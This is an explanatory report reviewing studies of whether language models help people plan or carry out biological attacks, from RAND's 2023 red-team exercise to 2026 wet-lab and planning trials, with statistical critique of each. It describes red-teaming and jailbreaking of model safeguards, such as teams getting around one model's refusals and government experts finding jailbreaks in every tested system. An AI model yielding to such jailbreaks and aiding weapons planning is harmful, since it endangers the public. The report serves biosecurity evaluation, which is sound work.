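RAND carried out the first such comparison. Its president, Jason Matheny, had been warning about AI and biological weapons since March 2023, so RAND had no obvious motive to play down the danger. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 45 researchers play the attackers in 15 teams of three.

The main result comes from 12 of these teams. Each worked on one of four invented scenarios, such as a doomsday cult that wanted to cause a global catastrophe. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan for a biological attack, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, a second had the internet and an AI model that RAND called LLM A, and a third had the internet and LLM B. RAND did not identify the models, which were available in summer 2023.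 It chose at random which teams received AI. The team members were not novices. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models well.

Four specialists in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). After the first round of scoring, the specialists who had given a plan its lowest and highest scores explained their reasons, and then everyone scored it again. The researchers combined the biological and operational scores into a single measure of viability:

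viability = √(biological score × operational score)

A plan that scores 3 on both counts has a viability of 3.0. A plan that scores 5 and 1 has the same simple average, but its viability is 2.2. The formula gives uneven plans a lower viability because an attack fails if either half of the plan fails.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
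| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with AI averaged 3.30, 0.22 points lower than the four teams without it. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). The study therefore gives no reason to think AI helped or hindered the teams.

But it does not rule out a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval calculated from the published scores runs from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues estimated that a study of this size could detect a difference of about one point, and that confirming a difference of 0.22 points would need a sample ten times larger. On their scale, one point separates a plan that is "extremely unlikely to succeed" from one that needs "substantial revisions".

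With so few teams, a single unusual one can also shift the result. The internet-only team in scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and it scored lowest of the four internet-only teams. Without that scenario, the teams with AI trail by almost 0.6 points.

The other three teams had AI and worked on scenario 3. Two of them had relevant operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest scores in the study. These two teams were the most similar to the people Amodei was worried about, who lack expert knowledge. But RAND had no comparable team without AI, so the study can't show whether the models helped them. The study mostly tested whether AI improves the plans of people who already have some relevant expertise.

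The last team was made up of people skilled at using and jailbreaking language models. Its plan had the best score, 5.24, but only four specialists assessed it, and it skipped the discussion round that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The researchers attributed the team's success to careful reading of scientific papers and found that jailbreaking had made no difference.

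None of the 15 plans reached the range that RAND considered satisfactory, and the study did not cover the laboratory work that a real attack would require. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of summer 2023, but added that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". RAND's public message was less careful. Walsh (2024) reports in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that RAND released the study with the unqualified conclusion that chatbots do not make biological attacks by terrorists or other private groups any more likely, which a study of 12 teams can't establish.

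### How refusals affected the RAND result

RAND tested the models with their safeguards in place, which probably explains part of the result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, especially about biology. One team found that it "was hard to even use as a research assistant" and went back to Google. When a model refuses a question, its users have to work much as the internet-only teams did, so similar scores are not surprising. The separate scores for operations and biology fit this explanation. Teams with LLM A scored 0.88 points higher than the internet-only teams on operations but 0.50 points lower on biology, though neither difference was statistically significant.

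Refusals explain the results for LLM B less well. It was more willing to discuss an attack, and one team reported that it could "easily get around its safeguards", though another sometimes needed four or five attempts to get an answer. But the teams with LLM B had the lowest average score. They spent time getting the model to answer and more time checking its answers. In scenario 1, the team with LLM B said it had obtained the information it needed, then produced the worst plan of the 12. This is a reason to be wary of any study that relies on users' own reports of how helpful a model was.

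The safeguards may have hidden some uplift, but the answers that got past them were not obviously useful. Mouton and colleagues did not test a model without guardrails, which Amodei's written forecast was about. Their result is better evidence of what an attacker could have done in 2023 with an ordinary commercial chatbot.

### OpenAI's test of GPT-4

OpenAI published a larger study on 31 January 2024, about a week after RAND's. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial involving 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned the members of each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The tasks covered the process of creating a biological threat from beginning to end. The experts given GPT-4 used a research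 version without the usual guardrails, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024).

Participants with GPT-4 did slightly better on average. These are their gains over the internet-only groups, on a ten-point scale:

| Group | Gain in accuracy | Gain in completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | 0.25 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant, and OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. The gains are not four independent pieces of evidence, because the same people produced the scores for accuracy and completeness. With roughly 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real but modest effect.

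Walsh also discusses a dispute over OpenAI's statistical correction. Researchers who make many comparisons will probably find a few that look significant by chance, so they often require stronger evidence for each one. This reduces false alarms but makes a real effect easier to miss. In safety research, missing a real danger may be the worse mistake, which is a good reason to publish the uncorrected results as well.

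The experts gained more than the students. They may have been better at spotting errors, as the researchers were in the Llama 2 study, or they may have benefited from a model that did not refuse. The trial can't separate these explanations if only the experts used the version without guardrails.

Readers interpreted OpenAI's results in opposite ways. DailyAI reported in its headline that GPT-4 might help someone make a bioweapon, while a post on the forum LessWrong was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*. The DailyAI headline is closer to the results, because OpenAI did find a small effect, though it could not distinguish it from chance.

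### Did the warnings run ahead of the evidence?

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) reviewed the published research and concluded that the available scientific evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biology. It also pointed out that media reports, often featuring the heads of think tanks and AI companies, had influenced policy in the United States, the UK and the European Union.

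Peppin and colleagues began their case about language models by noting that the MIT classroom exercise had no comparison group. The studies by RAND and OpenAI had one, and neither found a significant effect. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model in 2024 but did not give the sample size or say clearly whether the result was significant. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in all three of these later studies, so they were less independent than they looked. Peppin and colleagues also argued that information is only an early requirement for an attack. They knew of no study that had measured whether better access to information helped anyone with the later stages, such as laboratory work. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology likewise concluded in January 2024 that language models did not significantly increase the risk at that time.

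This is a fair criticism of anyone who claimed in 2023 that chatbots were already making biological attacks much easier. But Peppin and colleagues put too much weight on the lack of significant results, because the studies were too small to rule out uplift. Some of these researchers worked for Cohere and Mistral, which develop AI models and would have to comply with any new rules, so their reassurance needs outside checking as much as Amodei's warning does.

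Amodei could also reply that his main claim was about models two to three years away. A test of GPT-4 is weak evidence of whether a model in 2026 will be dangerous. Peppin and colleagues accepted this, writing that their review did not offer conclusions about future models and that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the risk. A year later RAND itself published Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), which argued that the newer models did make such weapons more likely.

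The reply does not fully answer the criticism, because a forecast needs a reliable starting point, and in July 2023 Anthropic had no measurement of how much its model helped beyond what the internet already offered. It also could not show the public how much a model would have to improve to supply every missing step. RAND's more reassuring conclusion had a similar gap. Mouton and colleagues judged that attack planning was beyond the models they tested, but they did not measure by how much, and they left open whether the next generation could do it.

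Evidence this thin justified some of the officials' actions better than others. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to test their most advanced systems for help with biological weapons and to report the results to the government. Weak evidence is enough to justify that requirement, since the tests produce better evidence. The order also set a special threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, based on the computing power used in training, which is harder to defend. Peppin and colleagues objected that smaller models sometimes match or outperform larger ones, so computing power is a poor guide to danger.

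### Was Amodei right about the models of 2023?

Amodei told senators that the models of the day could fill in some of the difficult steps towards a biological attack, "but incompletely and unreliably". The public evidence strongly supports him on these limits. Gopal's volunteers did not get all the information they needed, even from a model without safeguards, and they lost time on information it made up. RAND's teams had to check what the models told them, and all their plans had serious flaws.

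Amodei was right that the models were incomplete and unreliable, but there is much less support for his claim that they could already fill in some of the steps with knowledge that people could not find on Google or in textbooks. Mouton and colleagues reviewed their teams' conversation logs and found no critical information that gave the teams with AI a meaningful advantage. The most troubling answers generally matched material that was already online. This does not contradict Amodei, because Anthropic's experts spent more than 150 hours learning to get past one model's defences, while many of RAND's participants gave up and went back to Google. But the only evidence that a 2023 model offered something a search engine could not is Anthropic's unpublished research, so his claim remains unconfirmed.

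Matt Clifford's statement that people could already use AI to get "new recipes for bio weapons" held up less well. RAND's teams had more relevant experience than most would-be attackers and up to 80 hours per person, but none produced a plan that the specialists considered satisfactory.

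## Tests of biological knowledge and planning since 2025

RAND and OpenAI tested models from 2023, but Amodei's forecast concerned the models of July 2025 to July 2026. By then, AI companies, a government institute and outside researchers were testing newer models, both alone and with novices and trained biologists using them. Nearly all of these tests took place on paper or on a screen. They can show what a model knows and whether people can use that knowledge to make a sound plan. Testing whether anyone could carry out the plan requires laboratory trials, which are much rarer.

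### Models against expert virologists

In April 2025, researchers published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems that come up in virology laboratories. It leaves out openly hazardous material, but it is still a reasonable stand-in for the knowledge Amodei had in mind, because he had spoken of steps that nobody can look up on Google or in a textbook. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a person or model must pick every correct statement and no incorrect one, so judging nine statements out of ten correctly gets no credit.

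*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on which expert virologists got about 22% of the questions right. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of them, even within their own specialities.

Later models scored higher. In early summer 2026, Anthropic reported 56% for Claude Mythos 5, about the same as Mythos Preview a few months earlier. Open models, which anyone can download, also did well. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 of them on the questions that need no image, where experts averaged 21%. Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 52%, and the best of the 13, GLM-5.2, scored 56%. These scores are relevant to Amodei's worry about models without guardrails. But Reflection published the comparison in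 November 2026, after his forecast period had ended, so it doesn't show how many open models reached this level within that period.

### The UK government's tests

The UK government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the institute has since tested more than 30 models. It has no product to sell, so its results are a useful check on the companies' own. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025.

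On a set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions, people with PhDs scored 38%. The models of 2022 scored about 40% lower, and the best models of 2025 scored about 60% higher, or roughly 61%. The best models' lead was wider on questions asking for advice about experiments that had gone wrong, where experts scored 44% and the models scored almost 90% higher, or a little over 80%. In mid-2025, models also overtook experts for the first time at diagnosing laboratory problems from images.

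The institute also asked models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Graders scored them on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means the protocol lacks an essential component. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024, and the institute tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check that the scores were valid.

Models could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering, but they still struggled to complete the design and sometimes put the sequences in the wrong order. Outsiders have to take some of the results on trust, because AI models marked many of the answers and the institute keeps the details of its riskiest tasks secret.

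### What novices gained

Outscoring experts does not show that a model can help someone who does not know what to ask, so the institute had non-experts write protocols for recovering a virus, some with AI and some with only the internet. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9).

An odds ratio of 4.7 means that the odds of success, which are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, were 4.7 times as high with AI. The share of people who succeed rises by a smaller factor, called the risk ratio, which depends on how many succeed without AI. If 10% succeed without AI, about 34% succeed with it, a risk ratio of 3.4. If 50% succeed without it, about 82% succeed with it, a risk ratio of 1.6. Either gain would be substantial, and much larger than anything RAND or OpenAI found with the models of 2023.

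Zhang and colleagues, who mostly worked at Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, ran a broader study with 57 novices and eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people without a scientific background took the written tests over two months, alternating between using only the internet and using AI. The other 47, who had scientific or technical training and could program, did the longer computing tasks, mostly one each. Participants with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

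Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This too is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the risk ratio was about 3.4. The results varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | Average score, internet only | Average score, with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
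| Questions on laboratory work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Designing DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

The long virology task was the only one of the eight on which AI did not help. The researchers think this is because they had given every participant the scientific paper that described the method. If they are right, much of AI's help on the other tasks was in finding the right information, which matters less once someone has the right paper. This explanation is tentative because the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer.

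Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The conditions were unequal, since the experts had no AI and at most half an hour per question, while the researchers describe the novices as having "ample time".

On most tests, the best model working alone did better than the novices who used it. On a test of molecular biology, models scored 49% without human help, while novices with AI scored 25%. The novices were evidently overruling the model's correct answers or failing to elicit them. The main exception was a difficult general test called Humanity's Last Exam, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model scored 21%. A few participants found some of the test's questions in full online, so ordinary web searches may have contributed to that result.

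The novices also could not tell when they were right. When those with AI said they were 100% confident, only about 45% of their answers were correct. Someone following a long series of laboratory steps could lose weeks to one confident mistake and might never learn which step had caused the failure.

Almost 90% of the participants with AI gave no indication that safeguards had made their work difficult. This shows that a would-be attacker could learn a lot of relevant virology without making a request that a company would want to block. But most of the questions were about ordinary laboratory skills, and the participants were not asking for help with an attack, so Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that safeguards barely reduce dangerous use in realistic conditions.

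### Planning trials and the stricter safeguards of 2025

Anthropic went beyond exam questions and tested whether people could plan how to acquire a biological weapon. *Human uplift trials* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, describes the method. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. One group used basic internet resources, and the other could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps. The institute listed no trial of this kind for six other developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, although OpenAI had run its own study of GPT-4 in 2024.

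According to Zhang and colleagues, the trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 found notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, explains that the company could not rule out the level of uplift that ASL-3 is meant to guard against. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice cause severe biological harm.

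Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the ASL-3 safeguards. Separate programs, called classifiers, check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, vets users who need an exemption for legitimate research, and uses extra security to prevent theft of its models.

These measures made models harder to jailbreak, though not impossible. When the UK AI Security Institute compared two leading models released six months apart, an expert took 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across a range of harmful biology requests on the older model, and more than seven hours on the newer one. The institute has found such a jailbreak in every system it has tested. Anthropic later became much more cautious. It launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology queries blocked, according to the company's *Improving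 Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

Both companies tightened their safeguards at or just before the start of the period Amodei had named, which is consistent with his forecast. But the safeguards don't confirm it, because both companies were responding to uncertainty and Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. Better evidence has to come from what people managed to do with the models.

### Trained biologists with Claude

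The most informative of Anthropic's later trials asked biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or defence, to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Participants had 16 hours of working time. The graders looked for 18 critical failures, each of which would be enough by itself to ruin the procedure. Anthropic had removed the safeguards from the version of Mythos Preview that participants used, which makes this a fair test of Amodei's condition about guardrails. Anthropic published the results in its system card for Mythos Preview in spring 2026:

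| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six others who had only the internet. The groups were small, though, and their conditions differed. The group with Opus 4.5 could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may be why they did better than the group with the newer Opus 4.6.

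Nobody produced a complete protocol. The best attempt with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, the same as the best with Opus 4.6, and all but two participants had at least four. The lower average may mean that these biologists were closer to a working protocol, since a skilled person might notice and correct the last errors at the bench. It does not mean that they were already more dangerous, because a protocol with two critical failures fails just as surely as one with six if someone follows it exactly. Anthropic also cautions that even a perfect protocol would leave a lot of difficult practical work.

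Anthropic's result is hard to reconcile with the UK institute's finding that AI greatly improves a novice's chances of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed in difficulty and in how strictly they were graded. Anthropic deliberately chose a virus that is difficult even for experts. Its result is better evidence that AI's help can fall short on a hard task, while the institute's better supports the claim that AI helps novices.

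In a separate trial, ten biologists with PhDs used Mythos Preview to develop a detailed plan involving a catastrophic biological agent. Outside experts graded the plans and judged none to be both heavily improved by AI and likely to succeed. In some cases the model had elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to probe the model. Most rated it as a tool that saves an expert meaningful time, and only two biology experts thought it was as good as consulting a knowledgeable specialist. The specialists found that it helped most where the user knew least, though one suspected that people fail to notice errors outside their own field.

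Anthropic repeated the planning exercise with Mythos 5, this time with five teams of three. Each team had a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models, much like the mixed teams that RAND recruited in 2023. According to Anthropic, the teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, with the least uplift on acquiring and producing the agent. Anthropic also reported that every plan had critical gaps.

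The strongest result for Mythos 5 came from a harmless exercise in which six pairs, each with a biologist and a language-model expert, designed a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist beat all three pairs that had one. The pairs finished in 16 hours, and the graders estimated that the work would have taken about 72 working days without AI. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Six pairs are too few to establish that, and every pair had AI, so nobody knows how the specialists would have compared without it.

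### Amazon's study of four kinds of weapon

Anthropic's groups were small, and most of its participants had doctorates. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger study, which Amazon ran on a model it had not yet released. The study involved 527 people with limited training and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Those assigned to biology had taken at least one university-level course in a relevant subject but had not completed a degree in it. They are closer to the people Amodei warned about than biologists with PhDs are.

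In the biological, chemical and radiological scenarios, each participant played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Some participants planned with only a search engine, and others with the AI model. Another group planned without AI on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second, so the researchers could measure whether AI helped people improve an existing plan as well as write one from scratch. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

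Only the radiological plans showed what Amazon called material uplift, and the biological plans showed the least uplift of the four types. Experts estimated that an AI-assisted biological plan had, on average, a 7% chance of delivering a weapon and a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties.

Amazon's definition of material uplift was demanding. On at least one measure, AI had to produce a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scale for both new and revised plans. It is odd to require both, since an attacker needs only one of these kinds of help. Amazon also corrected for the large number of comparisons, as OpenAI had done in its GPT-4 study. In the chemical part of the study, AI came close to the threshold for improving the operational side of existing plans, but it produced no gain in the science.

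Even so, the study had 139 people working on the biological scenario, so it is good evidence that this model did not greatly expand what beginners could plan. It is weaker evidence about models from other companies. Amazon did not name the model in the paper, and the study ended before the company added its final protections. After the radiological result, Amazon retrained the model, updated its filters, and reported that the new version stayed below all the company's thresholds.

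### A small trial with an open model

In November 2026, Reflection AI published a trial of Beam, which it was about to release as an open model. Twenty people with no scientific background and at most an undergraduate education had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which Gopal's volunteers had also asked about in 2023. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, an existing open model.

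People with Kimi K3 averaged 6.6 points and people with Beam averaged 0.4. The difference is almost entirely due to one person with Kimi K3, who scored 56. Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial can't support this because nobody attempted the task with the internet alone. If internet users had also scored zero, Kimi K3 might have given one person a lot of help. Refusals may also have affected the results. In a separate test, Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 36%.

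Beam scored 61% on the exam questions about human pathogens, the highest of the 13 open models and almost twice the experts' score. Yet in the trial, nine of the ten novices who worked with it for five hours scored zero. Zhang's novices benefited far more from their models, but they were answering set questions and did not have to work out for themselves what a complete plan required.

### Can companies be trusted to set the thresholds?

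Most of the evidence about planning comes from companies that choose the tasks, decide what counts as a worrying result and then sell the model. Anthropic would have treated the virology trial as notable if participants with AI had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, but another evaluator could have set the threshold at three or five. Reflection judged Beam by whether it added to the risk from existing open models. By that standard, each new model can be slightly more dangerous than the last without counting as a material change.

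Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel weapons between two models. When it assessed Mythos Preview, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" teams with some expert support to develop weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Anthropic conceded that many models already met this definition if it was read literally, and said it would probably revise the wording. By the time it assessed Mythos 5, a model had to be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short, though it called this judgement much less clear than before. It also thought the model could probably speed up the work of well-resourced expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success", so it would have been hard to deny that Mythos 5 crossed the old threshold.

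Anthropic was open about the change, and it restricted the model's biology capabilities anyway. The companies have sometimes acted against their commercial interest, as when Anthropic and OpenAI tightened safeguards in 2025 without proof of danger. But a customer or a legislator should not have to rely on a company's goodwill. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the LessWrong forum about a later model, sensibly asks Anthropic to develop new tests with outside groups, run larger trials with people and commission independent assessments of the risk.

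The thresholds matter less for judging the 2023 forecasts than for deciding whether to release a model. Participants averaged 4.3 critical failures, and that result can be assessed without reference to Anthropic's limit of 1.8. The scores on virology questions do not depend on any company's threshold either, and the UK institute found much the same pattern with its own tests. The harder problem is that companies decide which trials to run. Participants had sixteen hours to write a plan that a determined attacker might work on for months, and a longer trial could have produced better protocols.

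### Were all the missing pieces there by July 2026?

The evidence on biological knowledge supports Amodei's forecast well, and it no longer comes only from Anthropic's unpublished research. By early 2026, Zhang and colleagues had shown that novices with AI could answer several times as many difficult laboratory questions as novices with the internet, and the best models scored well above human experts in the UK government's tests.

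Open models had probably come close to the same level. In late 2025, the UK institute estimated that they were four to eight months behind the leading commercial models. If that gap held, the open models of July 2026 matched the best commercial models of the preceding winter, which were already stronger than those used by the novices in Zhang's study.

However, no participant in Anthropic's trials up to early summer 2026 produced a plan or protocol without serious errors, although most had doctorates and the models had no safeguards. Amazon's much larger group of beginners gained little in biology. Amodei's forecast was about "all" the missing pieces, and by that wording it had not come true for planning when the period ended.

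Specialists who guided Mythos 5 through Anthropic's tests got further and judged the resulting scenarios largely feasible, although they were assessing their own work. Gopal and colleagues had found a similar gap between experts and volunteers in 2023. By mid-2026 the models knew far more, but people still needed considerable expertise to spot the models' mistakes. Anthropic nevertheless treats Mythos 5 as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with only a basic technical background, because it can't confidently rule this out. Its own trials have not yet shown anyone with that background succeeding.

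## Trials at the laboratory bench

Carrying out a sound plan still means growing cells, handling tiny volumes of liquid and noticing when something has gone wrong. Only one large public trial has tested whether AI helps novices do this kind of work. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI and biology, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, as the period in Amodei's forecast was beginning.

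### How the Active Site trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 participants who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

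The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. The first was learning to measure small volumes accurately with a pipette. The next three, the core tasks, were keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA into plasmids (molecular cloning), and getting cells to produce a virus. The fifth was measuring a quantity of RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Together the tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, the researchers chose a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself and used unrelated materials for each task.

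Each task came with a goal but no instructions. Participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Firewalls blocked the internet group from using AI tools, and nobody in either group could message an expert. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

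The AI group could switch freely between the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, with GPT-5 added in the sixth week. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, had a representative on the trial's advisory board and provided part of the funding. This is a reason for some caution, but Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success before the trial began, so nobody could pick a more favourable one afterwards.

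### What the novices achieved

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it. The table gives the success rates for each task, along with risk ratios and P values. Most of the success rates come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and the risk ratios and P values come from the full paper.

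| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a pipette | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.329 |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.759 |

The researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI, and found no sign of one (P = 0.759).

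The strongest evidence that AI helped comes from cell culture. People with AI reached the goal about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). But the researchers tested four tasks after the main measure and did not correct for the number of comparisons. A standard correction for four tests would require a P value below 0.0125, so even this result could be due to chance.

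Counting only finished tasks also hides partial progress, so Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and recorded how many people got through each. The AI group did better on 21 of them, all but the final step of molecular cloning. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task also counts as having passed the first four. The researchers used a statistical model that accounts for this, and estimated a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

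They also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI increased the success rate on a typical task of this kind 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, though it uses far more data. The best reading of the trial is that AI probably helped a little. Zhang and colleagues found that models from the same year helped much more on written and computer-based biology tasks.

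### What forecasters had expected

The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. Before it was known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table compares the respondents' median forecasts for the three core tasks with the assumption Hong and colleagues used to decide how many people to recruit.

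| Who | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trial researchers, when planning | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The virologists were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard the work was to learn. Yet they expected the smallest relative benefit from AI. Their median forecasts imply a risk ratio of about 1.3, close to the pooled estimate of 1.4, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. The virologists seem to have misjudged novices' ability more than AI's effect. The survey included only 17 virologists, though, so their median could easily have been different.

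Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When the forecasters imagined a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they put the risk at 0.7%. This fivefold gain in skill raised their estimate much less than fivefold, so they evidently regarded laboratory skill as only one of several obstacles to an attack.

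### How large an effect the trial could have missed

The trial was the largest of its kind, but it was still too small for its main measure. The researchers had planned for a rise in the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, which two groups of 75 would have had a 90% chance of detecting. Far fewer people succeeded than they had assumed, which made it hard to compare the groups.

Suppose that 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone and that AI really doubles this to 13.2%. Researchers commonly want a trial to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result if the effect is real. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

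(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 250

The first bracket contains the standard values for a 5% test and 80% power. The second reflects how much the two success rates would vary by chance. The last is the difference the trial is designed to detect, and because it is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Active Site's two groups had 76 and 77 people, less than a third of the number required.

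The trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate. For every five successes in the internet group, a true doubling would have produced about ten in the AI group on average, a difference that is not statistically significant in groups of this size. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 to reach significance, more than two and a half times the success rate. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

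The result makes a very large effect unlikely. The 95% interval for the risk ratio on the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by about 2.6. (The pooled estimate has the same upper limit by coincidence.) A threefold or fivefold gain from the models of mid-2025 fits the data poorly. A doubling remains possible, and it could matter a great deal if many people were trying.

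A larger trial would be expensive but affordable. One of the researchers, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put the trial's cost at $1.9 million and estimated that a well-known written test of biology skills had cost $2.9 million. People were scarcer than money, as four of them had worked on the trial for more than a year. The same researcher proposed running such trials twice a year, since companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Timing was a problem for the 2025 trial, because companies launched four new frontier models while it was under way.

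### The smaller trials

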